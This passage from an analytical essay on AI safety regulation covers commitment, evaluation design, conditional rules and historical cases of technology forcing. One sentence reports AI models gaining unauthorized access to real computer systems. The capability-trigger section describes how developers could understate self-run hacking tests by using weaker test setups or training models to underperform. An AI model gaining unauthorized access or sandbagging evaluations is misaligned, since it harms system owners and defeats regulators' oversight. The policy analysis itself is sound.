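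*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* also identifies a way to cheat. Suppose the rules allow at most 10 percent unsafe answers in each of two subjects, chemistry and biology. One model gives 18 percent unsafe answers about chemistry and none about biology, and another does the reverse. Both break the rules, but a developer that sends each request to one of the two at random will average 9 percent in each subject and pass without improving either model.

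The paper proves that this kind of scheme can deter every non-compliant developer and attract every compliant one only if every mixture of forbidden behaviors is also forbidden and the set of forbidden behaviors includes its own boundary. A checklist on which a model must pass every item usually fails the first condition. The regulator could forbid the mixtures too, but it would then exclude some compliant developers. Or it could limit the average rate of unsafe answers across biology and chemistry. Mixing forbidden behaviors cannot bring that average within the limit, but a model could then make up for a serious weakness in biology with a good record in chemistry.

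Even when the pass mark is fixed in advance, an evaluation is only as good as its sample of questions. A regulator can test a model on thousands of everyday requests, but it has no way to take a random sample of future catastrophes.

### Announced and secret tests

A developer has to know roughly what the test will cover to bet sensibly. Announcing a test early also guides safety investment. A developer that knows two years ahead that it must show its model cannot help with cyberattacks can hire the right researchers and build the tools to measure this. If it knows only that there will be a test, it may spread its money thinly over many possible dangers or wait to be told. Keeping a test's subject secret therefore has much the same drawback as setting a requirement late.

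But publishing the questions gives developers a reason to train their models on them. Suppose a model should refuse 1,000 dangerous requests. Training it to refuse any one of them costs $100,000, and a method that makes it refuse all of them costs $30 million. If the regulator publishes the 50 requests it will use, the developer can pass for $5 million without training the model to refuse the other 950.

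If the regulator instead picks 50 at random and keeps them secret, this shortcut is no longer worthwhile. A developer that fixed 950 requests one at a time would spend $95 million and still have only about a 7 percent chance of refusing all 50. The general method is cheaper and certain to pass. The developer can work this out in advance if it knows the subject, the pass mark and how the regulator chooses the questions.

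The regulator can commit to the pass mark without revealing the questions, as a school can publish a syllabus and grading scheme before an exam. The regulator can also release some practice questions chosen in the same way as the real ones, so that developers can estimate how their models will do. This works less well when there are few good questions. For some dangers, such as biological weapons, even practice questions could help an attacker.

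Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to check that the regulator has kept its promise. A regulator that saw a model doing well could choose harder questions and leave the pass mark unchanged, which would bring back the ratchet effect. To prevent this, the regulator could deposit the questions with an independent body before testing starts and let the developer inspect them afterwards.

Once the developer has seen the questions, however, the regulator cannot safely use them again. Even without an inspection, a developer that runs the test on its own servers may be able to read the questions in its records. With several new models a year from each developer, the regulator would need a steady supply of new questions and would have to show that they were as difficult as the old ones.

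## Rules that say in advance how they will change

Before developers invest, a regulator can commit to a published rule that sets out which requirement will apply under which circumstances, rather than to a single requirement. Developers can then plan around the rule, and the regulator can still use information that arrives later. How well this works depends mostly on where that information comes from and who can tamper with it.

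### Letting developers choose from a menu

If only the developer knows its costs, the regulator can learn about them by offering a choice of terms, like the earlier choice between a safety level of 0.833 and one of 0.625 with a payment. In the dollar example, suppose the regulator lets a developer meet the strict level with no fee or the moderate level with a $45 million fee. A developer that meets neither pays a fine of more than $80 million. The table gives the developer's total cost in millions of dollars, including the fixed cost of investing and the fee.

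| Developer | Strict level | Moderate level with the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Has not invested | 130 | 85 |
| Has invested, high-cost type | 95 | 80 |
| Has invested, low-cost type | 55 | 70 |

Both types of developer invest. The low-cost developer chooses the strict level and the high-cost developer pays the fee. Average social cost is 100, which is the first best, compared with 105 under a single strict requirement.

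One type of firm saves $30 million by meeting the moderate level instead of the strict one, and the other saves $60 million, so any fee between those amounts would separate them. D'Amato and Dijkstra use the same limits for the contract that they set aside as unrealistic. They worry about verifying a firm's technology, but the regulator in this example only has to check the level of safety, because skipping the investment never pays. This helps little with frontier AI, where the level of safety is harder to check than the technology.

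The payments are the other obstacle. The high-cost developer is better off than under a single strict requirement, which would cost it $95 million, but the public might see the fee as a price for permission to be less safe. The regulator could instead drop the fee and pay slightly more than $30 million to any developer that meets the strict level. Each type of developer would choose the same level as it would with the fee, but the money would go to a company whose costs were already low. If raising each dollar in taxes did more than about 33 cents of damage elsewhere in the economy, a single strict requirement would be better.

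Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, designed a menu for a regulator that wants to leave the firm as little profit as it can. The firm reports its cost, and the report determines its price and subsidy. Saglam (2022), in *Incentives of a Monopolist for Innovation under Regulatory Threat*, gives the formulas for a simple case. Suppose that customers buy 100 units minus the price in dollars, that the regulator thinks any unit cost from $0 to $100 is equally likely, and that it counts a dollar of profit as worth half a dollar to consumers. The price is then 1.5 times the reported cost, and a firm that reports more than about $67 may not sell at all. A report of $10 brings a price of $15 and a subsidy of $1,983. A report of $40 brings a price of $60 and a tax of $267. The firm's profit is:

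| True cost per unit | Profit if it reports $10 | Profit if it reports $40 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2,408 | $1,733 |
| $40 | –$142 | $533 |

Each firm does best by telling the truth. The price of $60 is well above the high-cost firm's true cost, so its customers buy too little. The regulator accepts this because selling fewer units reduces what a low-cost firm would gain by pretending to have high costs, so that firm needs a smaller reward for honesty. For the same reason, an AI regulator that had to reward developers for honesty might set the moderate level below what would otherwise be best for a high-cost developer.

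The menu in the dollar example fails without payments, because every developer would choose the moderate level. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, rule out payments in Baron and Myerson's problem and find conditions under which the best policy is just a price cap. The counterpart in AI is a return to the single requirement, a minimum level of safety that developers may exceed.

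A regulator might impose a delay instead of a payment. If developers that chose the moderate level had to postpone release, and the delay cost them just over $30 million, both types would still make the right choice. But nobody receives what the developer loses by waiting, so average social cost would rise to about 115, which is worse than under a single strict requirement. McClellan's fast track for drug approval avoids this problem because an honest company with a promising product rarely suffers the penalty.

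### Requirements that change when facts change

The regulator can also tie the requirement to something other than the developer's choices. In a **conditional rule**, the regulator sets out in advance how the requirement will change when specified facts become known.

In the earlier example of uncertain harm, suppose the regulator announces at the outset that it will require 0.333 if the harm turns out to be small and 0.905 if it is large. These are the levels it would choose after waiting if the developer had invested, but now the developer can't get a more lenient level by not investing. Under this rule, investing saves the developer 0.186 on average, so it invests whenever the fixed cost is below 0.125, the threshold for investment to be worthwhile for society.

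| Fixed cost | Social cost, one level fixed first | Social cost, waiting | Social cost, conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.133 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 0.08 | 0.163 | 0.187 | 0.142 |

The conditional rule matches waiting in the first row and beats both alternatives in the second. The regulator must still commit to it, because if the developer did not invest and the harm turned out to be large, the regulator would prefer to relax the requirement from 0.905 to 0.655. The rule must also depend on a fact that the developer cannot influence and that both sides will accept once it is known, and few facts about the harm from AI meet both conditions.

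The simplest trigger is a date. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), by the US technology policy think tank ITIF, reviews research on when environmental rules lead to innovation. One of the 12 conditions it lists is that the industry expects the rules to become stricter over time. Tightening the rules on set dates avoids the ratchet effect because the tightening doesn't depend on how well firms have done. If a regulator announced today that developers would have to block 95 percent of jailbreak attempts next year and 97 percent the year after, no developer could soften the schedule by holding back a good method. The drawback is that the schedule would stay the same even if blocking attempts became far easier or harder than expected.

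A requirement tied to what the industry has achieved would avoid that drawback, but *Innovation under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* (Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné, 1995) warns that it gives firms a reason to slow their own progress.

*Green Technology Development and Adoption*, by Wang, Cho and Scheller-Wolf, presents a more encouraging model, in which a stricter standard becomes more likely as more firms voluntarily adopt a green technology. Strengthening this link leads more firms to adopt the technology once it exists, presumably because a firm that held out could be unprepared when the standard arrived. But it may discourage firms from developing the technology if competition is intense. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the study, a rule based on industry capability may encourage innovation where firms can easily catch up with a new technology. In AI,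 such a rule might help to spread a safeguard that already works, such as an inexpensive classifier, but it would be a riskier way to get developers to invent one.

### Triggers that developers measure themselves

The most natural trigger for AI is a model's capabilities. For example, a stricter requirement could apply once a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help. Several companies have written thresholds like this into their own safety policies. An advantage of capability triggers over requirements based on cost is that a developer can make safety cheaper without making the stricter requirement apply sooner.

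However, the developer usually runs the tests. Suppose the strict level applies to any model that completes at least 70 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and complying would cost the developer an extra $30 million. A developer whose model scores 72 percent could retest it with less time or fewer software tools and report 68 percent. It could defend either set-up as reasonable. It could also train the model to do worse on these tasks, or release a version from slightly earlier in training. A cluster of models scoring just below 70 percent would suggest that some developers had cheated, but would not show which ones.

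Competition authorities face a similar problem when companies ask for permission to fix prices on the grounds that greener technology is expensive. *Green antitrust conundrum* (2024) models an authority that can investigate such claims. If the authority has no reason to investigate, companies fix high prices whenever they can, even when the new technology is cheap. When it has some reason to investigate, companies break the terms only some of the time. The paper also finds that society would sometimes do better if the authority committed to investigating every case.

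A hypothetical example shows why committing to inspections can help. Suppose a developer saves $30 million by hiding a dangerous capability. If an audit finds the capability, the developer has to meet the strict level after all and pay a $120 million fine. Hiding then loses money on average if the chance of an audit is above 20 percent. An audit costs the regulator $3 million, and finding a hidden capability is worth $20 million to the public.

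A regulator that decides case by case will audit only if it thinks at least 15 percent of reports are false. If every developer were honest, the regulator would stop auditing, and some developers would start to cheat. In equilibrium, it audits a fifth of the reports and 15 percent of them are false, which costs the public an average of $3 million per report. If the regulator commits to auditing a quarter of all reports, nobody cheats and the average cost is $750,000. The regulator then has to keep paying for audits that never find anything, and a legislature looking for savings may see no reason to fund them.

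A rule could instead use a trigger that outsiders can measure, such as the computing power used to train a model. This is harder to understate but a poorer guide to danger, because better training methods can produce the same capability with less computation. A regulator could use computing power to decide which models need an independent test, then base the requirement on the result.

### Capping how fast a technology grows

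A regulator can also use a conditional rule to control how quickly a technology spreads. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad, and that cannot reverse an increase. Scale could mean, for example, the number of users or how far development has gone. People learn about the technology both by scaling it up, which risks spreading something dangerous, and by letting time pass, which delays the benefits.

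The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it does not bear all the harm or because it gets an outsized share of the gains. The regulator does not know what else the firm knows or exactly how much risk it wants to take. Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit, which works as follows:

1. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology in this period if it were in charge, using only public information and allowing for what it may learn later.
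2. It makes that level the cap. The firm may choose any level up to the cap without paying anything, and may not exceed it.
3. As the technology spreads and time passes, new public information arrives, and the regulator sets the next cap in the same way.

Their first theorem is that no policy, including a tax of any complexity, has a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit. The firm may know nothing the regulator doesn't, so no policy can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by running the technology itself. The speed limit always does at least this well. If the firm goes up to the cap, the result is what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stays below the cap, it has either learned something worrying or wants to wait for more information, and a regulator more cautious than the firm would agree with its decision.

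Suppose each user of a good technology brings a benefit of $100 to the public and $100 to the firm. Each user of a bad one does $200 of harm, of which the firm bears only $100. The public would want to stop adding users if the chance of a bad technology were above 33 percent, while the firm would stop only above 50 percent, so the public is better off whenever the firm stops voluntarily. But a firm that privately puts the chance at 40 percent will keep growing until it reaches the cap, and the regulator will not learn its estimate. The theorem does not apply to a firm that is more cautious than society, since a cap cannot make it speed up.

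The second theorem concerns commitment. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if, at every point, the regulator has no replacement for the rest of the policy that would do at least as well whatever the firm knows and wants, and better in some case. This includes points the firm would never reach under the policy, and payments already made do not count. The definition is less demanding than the earlier one, which required the regulator's best choice.

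The speed limit passes this test because each cap is what the regulator would want at that point. Other policies with the same worst-case guarantee must have the same caps, but they can add payments below the cap, such as a reward for growing all the way to it. Once the firm had started to grow, the regulator would want to cancel the reward, because without it some firms would stop earlier, which would benefit the public. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that needs no commitment.

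This does not weaken the case for committing to a safety requirement, because the firm in the model chooses how far to scale the technology, not how safe to make it. In an extension by Koh and Sanguanmoo, a bad technology can become good as researchers find ways to reduce the harm. A slower pace then also gives researchers more time, but their rate of progress does not depend on how much the firm spends on safety. In the earlier models, the reason to commit was to protect that spending.

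A developer that could invest in safety might invest more under a speed limit, because favorable evidence would raise the limit. But it would also have a reason to delay bad news until it had grown. Developers cannot do this in the model, because public information arrives automatically as the technology spreads. In AI, however, much of the evidence comes from tests that developers run and choose whether to publish.

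The cap would also be hard to enforce. A regulator could count a model's users fairly easily, but this would miss the copies a developer runs for its own research. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them. They also wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 call for a pause in large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. Anthropic later described how its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule, news like that could be a reason to slow further growth, even if earlier growth had been justified.

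### How much freedom to leave the official

So far we have assumed that the regulator wants what is best for society. A legislature might worry that the official who applies its law will relax requirements under pressure, but also recognize that she will know things about developers that the legislature doesn't. It therefore has to decide how much freedom to give her.

In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) work out how much discretion to give a central bank that has private information about the economy but is tempted to create too much inflation. The best rule is a legal cap on inflation, with the bank free to choose any rate below it. The cap should be tighter when the temptation is stronger relative to the importance of the bank's information. If the temptation is severe and the information matters little, the bank should have no discretion.

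If an official is tempted to relax safety requirements, the law needs to set a minimum requirement instead of a cap. In the running example, with cost types of 0.6 and 0.2 and a fixed cost of 0.06, suppose the official sets the requirement after the developer has decided whether to invest. The table compares three laws, both when she can also see the developer's cost type and when she can't.

| What the law lets the official require | Social cost if she can see the type | Social cost if she cannot |
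|---|---|---|
| Any level | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Any level from 0.625 upward | 0.195 | 0.204 |
| Only 0.714 | 0.203 | 0.203 |

As before, neither type invests if the official is free to relax the requirement to 0.5. A legal minimum of 0.625 prevents this. Not investing now costs a developer 0.195 instead of 0.125, so both types invest. An official who can see a developer's type then sets the right level for each, which achieves the first best.

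If the official cannot see a developer's type, a high-cost developer expects that investing will bring a requirement of at least 0.714, so it doesn't invest. The legislature then does slightly better by fixing the requirement at 0.714 itself. This fits Athey and colleagues' result, because discretion is worth giving only to an official who knows something useful. A legislature might therefore give a new agency with few technical staff little room to adjust its requirements, and more once the agency can judge developers' costs for itself.

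### Threatening to regulate

A government that has not agreed on any requirement may still be able to threaten one. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné give the example of Klaus Töpfer, a German environment minister who threatened to make carmakers take back the 2 million cars scrapped in the country each year. Carmakers, especially Volkswagen, hurried to set up efficient ways of taking cars apart. Töpfer's original deadline of 1993 passed without the tougher rules.

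In their model, a government decides in each period whether to impose a strict standard immediately or wait. If it waits, a domestic firm decides whether to invest in developing its own cleaner technology, which takes two stages. If the standard arrives before the firm has finished, the firm must license foreign technology, which is its worst outcome. The government would prefer the firm to be ready, but its threat to regulate is credible because it would rather regulate an unprepared firm than leave things as they are.

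If development is cheap enough, the firm goes ahead without a threat of regulation, and if it is too expensive, the government regulates at once. At costs in between, the government regulates with some probability in each period, just high enough to make development worth trying. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné see uncertainty as a way to vary the strength of a policy that a government can otherwise only impose in full or not at all.

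A low probability of regulation can be enough to make a firm try. Suppose a firm in the final stage can spend $30 million a year for a 50 percent chance of success. Success is worth $40 million to the firm, regulation before success costs it $60 million, and the firm values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's. Without the threat of regulation, the firm would not try. A yearly chance of regulation of about 7 percent would make it willing, because a firm that does nothing faces the same risk again every year.

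The threat works less well when the government cares more about having a successful domestic firm, since it then loses more by regulating too early. *Remarks on Environmental Regulation, Firm Behavior and Innovation* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 1999) describes the case that inspired the model. In the 1980s, Peugeot was developing a "lean-burn" engine that would pollute less without a catalytic converter. The French government delayed European emission rules for years to protect the company. When it had to impose them, Peugeot's development effort ended. The paper concludes that such threats require foresight and a commitment that outlasts the current government, although nobody can know whether an earlier threat would have produced a working engine. A government that openly wants its own AI companies to win a race would have similar difficulty threatening them.

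Saglam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about threats. In his model, the regulator announces how likely it is to regulate a monopolist's prices, and the monopolist then decides how much to spend on cutting its costs. In his main calculations, the monopolist spends less when regulation is more likely, because regulation would take away part of the profit from lower costs. If the regulator values the firm's profit as much as consumers' gains, the best probability of regulation is 13 percent. If it values profit about half as much or less, it should regulate for certain.

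The two models differ in what the firm gets for its effort. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné's firm benefits if it has finished developing its technology when the standard arrives, whereas Saglam's monopolist loses part of what it gained. A threat should therefore encourage safety investment only if the investment leaves a developer better off once the rules come. It would be hard to use such a threat precisely. An agency could not openly decide by lottery each year whether to regulate, and it could not hold ordinary political uncertainty at 7 percent to match a model's result.

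### Protecting developers that invest early

A developer that fears hold-up by the regulator may want a guarantee that its requirement will not become stricter for some time after it invests. Petersson (2026), a student thesis on the European car industry, describes how costly, irreversible investments make firms depend on credible long-term policy.

In one version of Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné's model, the government stops threatening the firm after its first success. The prospect of escaping the threat encourages the firm to make the early effort. But the government may then have to wait a very long time for the finished technology.

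The dollar example shows how long a guarantee might need to be. Suppose the regulator knows that a developer is low-cost and plans to release four models. It currently requires the moderate level, but would move to the strict level once the developer had invested. It promises to keep the moderate level for a certain number of models if the developer makes the $5 million investment. If the developer does not invest, it will pay $160 million over the four models. The other figures, in millions of dollars, are:

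| Models covered by the guarantee | Developer's cost if it invests | Does it invest? | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 205 | No | 480 |
| 1 | 175 | No | 480 |
| 2 | 145 | Yes | 365 |
| 3 | 115 | Yes | 385 |
| 4 | 85 | Yes | 405 |

The best guarantee is the shortest one that gets the developer to invest. A regulator unsure of the developer's costs should make it somewhat longer than seems necessary, because covering one model too many raises social cost by $20 million while covering one too few raises it by $115 million.

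A regulator would also have to define what counts as investing. If the test is how much a developer spends, developers may qualify with cheap projects that do little for safety. If the guarantee is open only to developers that invest by a certain date, newer companies will face stricter rules than established rivals. And if it covers existing models, a developer may keep updating an old model to avoid the requirements for a new one.

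The hardest case is a danger discovered while the guarantee is in force. No government would let a developer keep selling a model that proved far more dangerous than expected, so a guarantee without exceptions would not be credible. But if the regulator could tighten the requirement for any reason, the guarantee would be worthless. A better exception would let the regulator tighten the requirement if independent evidence shows that the harm is greater than expected, but not because the developer has found a cheaper way to comply.

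## What happened when other industries were given standards they could not yet meet

In 1970 the US Congress set pollution limits that no car on sale could meet. This is called **technology forcing**, because firms have to develop something new to comply. It is an extreme form of commitment, since the government promises to impose a requirement before anyone knows what it will cost to meet or whether firms can meet it. The questions to ask about each case below are what the regulator knew about costs, whether it kept its promise, and what firms invested.

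### Car exhaust, 1970 to 1981

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 required 1975 cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than 1970 cars. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90 percent from their 1971 level a year later, as Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) explain in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. Lawmakers knew that the technology did not exist, but most of them thought that only a firm demand would make the industry develop it, according to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*. (MECA represents companies that make emission controls, so it has an interest in telling the story this way.)

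The law's only exception let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the 1975 limits for a single year if the carmakers had tried in good faith, the technology was unavailable, and a delay was essential to the public interest. An independent study by the National Academy of Sciences also had to support the claim that the technology was unavailable.

Volvo asked for the extra year in March 1972, and Chrysler, Ford, General Motors (GM) and International Harvester soon followed. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused all five requests in May. The four American companies went to court, and in February 1973 the judges told him to reconsider. They thought that wrongly refusing a delay would do more damage than wrongly granting one.

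Ruckelshaus had little independent information. Since 1969, a legal settlement had barred carmakers from sharing their emissions research, creating what Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* calls an information vacuum. The EPA therefore held more than two weeks of hearings and subpoenaed company documents. The results appear in the Senate Subcommittee on Air and Water Pollution's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973).

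All the carmakers claimed that the catalytic converter, a device that destroys pollutants in the exhaust, was not ready. Chrysler reported that up to 40 percent of converters had failed in its tests. EPA staff found that companies often counted any physical damage as a failure. One badly melted Chrysler converter still removed 70 percent of the hydrocarbons and 90 percent of the carbon monoxide.

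Progress had also been fast. In May 1972, no company had run a car for the required 50,000 miles within the limits. Eleven months later, three of GM's six latest test cars had done so and two more had come close. The EPA expected the 1975 controls to add about $160 more to the price of a car than the 1973 controls did, including $57 for the converter, which was less than people had feared.

The EPA then estimated, at 95 percent confidence, the minimum share of each company's 1975 sales that would pass. This was 93 percent for GM, 55 percent for Ford, 26 percent for American Motors and International Harvester, and zero for Chrysler. Ruckelshaus thought the true figures were probably high enough, but he based his decision on the risk of making more than 10 million converters in the first year, when nobody had mass-produced them before. A fault could have stopped assembly lines across the country.

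He might have discounted this warning if only carmakers had given it, since they had an interest in a delay. But two companies that made converters or their parts gave the same warning, although a delay would cost them sales. An AI regulator could likewise question firms that sell safety tools. Such firms gain from strict rules, so their doubts that a requirement can be met are more believable than their assurances that it can.

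In April 1973, Ruckelshaus granted the extra year but set interim limits. The limits for California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, were strict enough to require converters. The table gives the limits in grams per mile.

| Limit | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
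| 1970 law, for 1975 and 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Interim limit for 1975, other states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Law as amended in 1977, for 1980 and 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

He considered a single national limit between the two interim ones. It would have forced the companies with the weakest technology to fit converters while letting the leaders do without them, so the wrong companies would have gained experience with converters. Starting with one state made every company fit them to part of its range. An AI regulator could similarly apply a strict requirement first to one part of every developer's business, such as the models it sells to hospitals.

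Time magazine reported that the compromise outraged both sides about equally. Almost all carmakers installed converters in 1975, according to a report for the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution agency. Lead ruins the catalyst, so a second rule was needed to make the converters work. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* describes how in 1974 the EPA began to require unleaded gasoline for cars with converters.

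The final limits were repeatedly postponed. By March 1975 the EPA was considering another one-year delay, for 1977 cars, according to an article in the Congressional Record. In 1977 Congress put off the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the other two to 1981, and raised the nitrogen oxide limit to two and a half times its earlier level. Even the looser limit required a more advanced "three-way" converter. A court opinion published by FindLaw quotes a senator who wanted at least two more years for American Motors, because it would have to buy a complete control system from a larger rival.

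So the government kept its original limits for two of the three pollutants, but they took effect five or six years late. Carmakers still invested, and by 1973 they had committed money to factories and tools before they finished designing the converters. Yao's model, in which the car industry holds back research to win a lenient standard, fits this only partly, because the industry won its first delay at a time of rapid progress. Cars are now 99 percent cleaner than in 1970, according to *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made everyone's air cleaner* (Resilience, 2026).

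### Who has the power to grant a delay

The same carmakers faced a second demand at about the same time, with much worse results. In 1970, federal safety officials ordered them to provide automatic crash protection, which in practice meant airbags. The deadlines were July 1973 for front seats and July 1974 for all seats, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years.

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that airbags were not harder or more expensive to adopt than catalytic converters, and that the outcomes differed because of politics and how the agencies carried out the rules. Lee and colleagues, summarizing an earlier version of the argument, write that the EPA could delay the emission limits by only one year without an act of Congress, whereas the safety agency could postpone its own deadline. Carmakers therefore had more to gain from pressuring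 the safety agency.

Lee and colleagues are not convinced, because they think companies' ability to introduce both devices by the mid-1970s is weak evidence of how difficult the devices were to develop, especially when carmakers and suppliers had to work together. Two cases are also too few to separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the agency's powers. But the comparison suggests that a legislature that wants developers to believe a deadline should think carefully about who is allowed to move it.

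The California Air Resources Board could move the deadline it set in its zero-emission vehicle mandate. In 1990 the board required that 2 percent of the cars large carmakers offered in the state produce no exhaust emissions from 1998, rising to 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. In practice this meant battery-powered cars. GM had unveiled an electric prototype called the Impact that January, and many accounts credit it with persuading the board that such cars were feasible. If they are right, this was an example of the ratchet effect, because GM faced a stricter requirement after showing what it could build.

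The board knew much less about the cost of batteries than the EPA had known about converters. In 1996, after experts advised that good enough batteries would not be ready in time, it dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 and kept only the 10 percent requirement for 2003. Later revisions let carmakers meet much of that requirement with hybrids and very clean gasoline cars. GM turned its prototype into the EV1, leased roughly 1,100 of them, and then ended the program.

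It is hard to say whether this was a failure. Carmakers invested in batteries and electric motors, which they might not have done otherwise, and the board did not force them to sell cars that few people would have bought. But a carmaker that had ignored the mandate in 1990 would have lost little by 2003. California later made its targets much stricter, and in 2022 it required all new cars to be zero-emission or plug-in hybrid by 2035. In 2025 Congress voted to cancel the federal permission that this rule depended on, so a state may be unable to keep a promise even if it wants to.

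Carmakers sometimes accept stricter rules in return for more certainty. Lee and colleagues describe a late-1990s program in which companies could choose to meet emissions limits tighter than the national ones, and were bound by them once they agreed. They joined because the EPA offered stable rules and brought federal and Californian standards closer together. The EPA traded a guarantee for cleaner cars, although the companies already had to build such cars for California.

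### When a company already has the answer

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, went more smoothly. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators and foam, and as solvents. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their own deadline up to 1996.

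According to the models of hold-up, tightening a rule twice in five years should discourage investment. It did not here, probably because some CFC manufacturers could also sell the replacements. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) mentions that DuPont, one of Puller's examples, held patents on several promising substitutes and may have seen the phase-out as a chance to gain market share.

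The US government had poor information about costs at first. The 1986 analysis that most influenced its decision to sign the treaty generally overestimated the cost, while a revised analysis from 1988 was more accurate. In 1986 nobody had a commercial way to make the refrigerant HFC-134a, but from 1991 most new American car air conditioners used it. Companies that used CFCs as a solvent also found cheaper solutions, such as other solvents and processes that needed less solvent.

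An AI developer would be in DuPont's position if it could sell its safeguards to other developers. But DuPont's customers had to buy a replacement once the old chemicals were gone, while other AI developers may be able to copy a published method or build their own.

### A promised price that was too high

Governments can also commit to a price. Under a feed-in tariff, the owner of a solar panel receives a fixed payment for each unit of electricity, usually for many years. The long promise matters because owners pay nearly all the cost of a panel at the start and have no protection if the government later cuts the payment.

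Suppose a government promises to pay households 30 cents a unit for solar power for 20 years. The power costs 25 cents a unit to produce, and the government expects 10,000 households to join. Each produces 3,000 units a year, so the government expects to pay $9 million a year. If the cost then falls to 15 cents, the profit triples from 5 cents a unit to 15. If 40,000 households join before the government reacts, it owes $36 million a year, or $720 million over 20 years. A payment of 20 cents would have given them the original profit of 5 cents a unit.

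Something similar happened in several European countries as panels became cheaper. Besides the British case described earlier, D'Amato and Dijkstra cite reports that costs in Germany rose far above the government's expectations. Italy's regulator could not directly control how much capacity investors installed in a year, so it could not control the cost.

In these cases the commitment worked, because people believed it and invested, but the price was wrong. A government can see this kind of mistake quickly because it gets the bill. If it had instead required a certain number of panels, falling costs would have made the requirement too lenient, and no bill would have shown that more panels could have been installed. Similarly, no bill would reveal that an AI safety requirement was too easy.

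One remedy is to announce at the outset that the payment for *new* panels will fall as more people install them. Existing owners keep what they were promised, and the government does not have to forecast the cost of panels. This is a conditional rule with a fairly good trigger, because no single household can affect the total.

### How accurate official cost forecasts have been

The converter and the CFC phase-out both cost less than officials had first expected, and many environmentalists think this is the normal pattern. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) tested the idea by comparing cost forecasts for 28 rules with later estimates of their actual costs. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules, too low for 3, and either about right or impossible to judge for the other 11.

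Forecasts of the cost of removing each unit of pollution, however, were often accurate for rules from the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency, and they were too low about as often as too high. Total costs came in below forecast largely because the rules achieved less than officials had expected. After a 1976 rule on emissions from coke ovens, for example, the industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. Judged by spending alone, the rule would have looked like better value than it was.

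With rules that used economic incentives, by contrast, officials consistently overestimated unit costs, and unexpected innovation seems to have been an important reason. Before the US started trading permits for sulfur dioxide, some in the industry predicted costs of up to $1,500 a ton. By early 1999, a permit cost about $150. Power companies had learned to burn more low-sulfur coal in old boilers, and their filters worked better than expected. This is some evidence for leaving AI developers free to choose how they meet a safety requirement.

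Forecasts are sometimes wrong because people adapt. In the 1970s, officials estimated that a limit on one chemical in beef would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers changed how they managed their herds and had to destroy only three cows.

Harrington and colleagues also explain why these stories can be misleading. Suppose an industry protests that a rule is too expensive and wins a delay. When the rule takes effect, compliance turns out to be cheap, and critics accuse the industry of exaggerating the cost. But the delay may have given firms time to find a cheaper method. If the rule had taken effect at once, the industry's original estimate might have been right.

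Later studies have found a weaker pattern. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reviews 34 comparisons across 24 regulations and finds only a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. In one of these cases, the EPA greatly underestimated costs. It required fuel companies to use growing amounts of biofuel, partly because it assumed that more advanced biofuels would soon be available, but they arrived late. In 2013 and 2014, the price of compliance credits rose as much as 1,400 percent above the agency's cost estimate, though speculation probably explains some of this. The price fell after the EPA announced it would reduce the required amounts.

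*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examines why cost forecasts go wrong, using 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. It found that for nearly 70 percent of the rules, firms complied in a substantially different way than the agency had expected. For AI, this may matter more than the average forecasting error. If an official estimates the cost of a requirement by assuming that developers will use one particular safeguard, the estimate is likely to be for the wrong method of compliance.

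Averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost can also make forecasts look too high when they are not. Suppose officials forecast that two rules will cost $100 million each, but one actually costs $50 million and the other $200 million. The forecasts were 2 times and 0.5 times the actual costs, so on average they look 25 percent too high. But the rules cost $250 million in total, more than the $200 million forecast.

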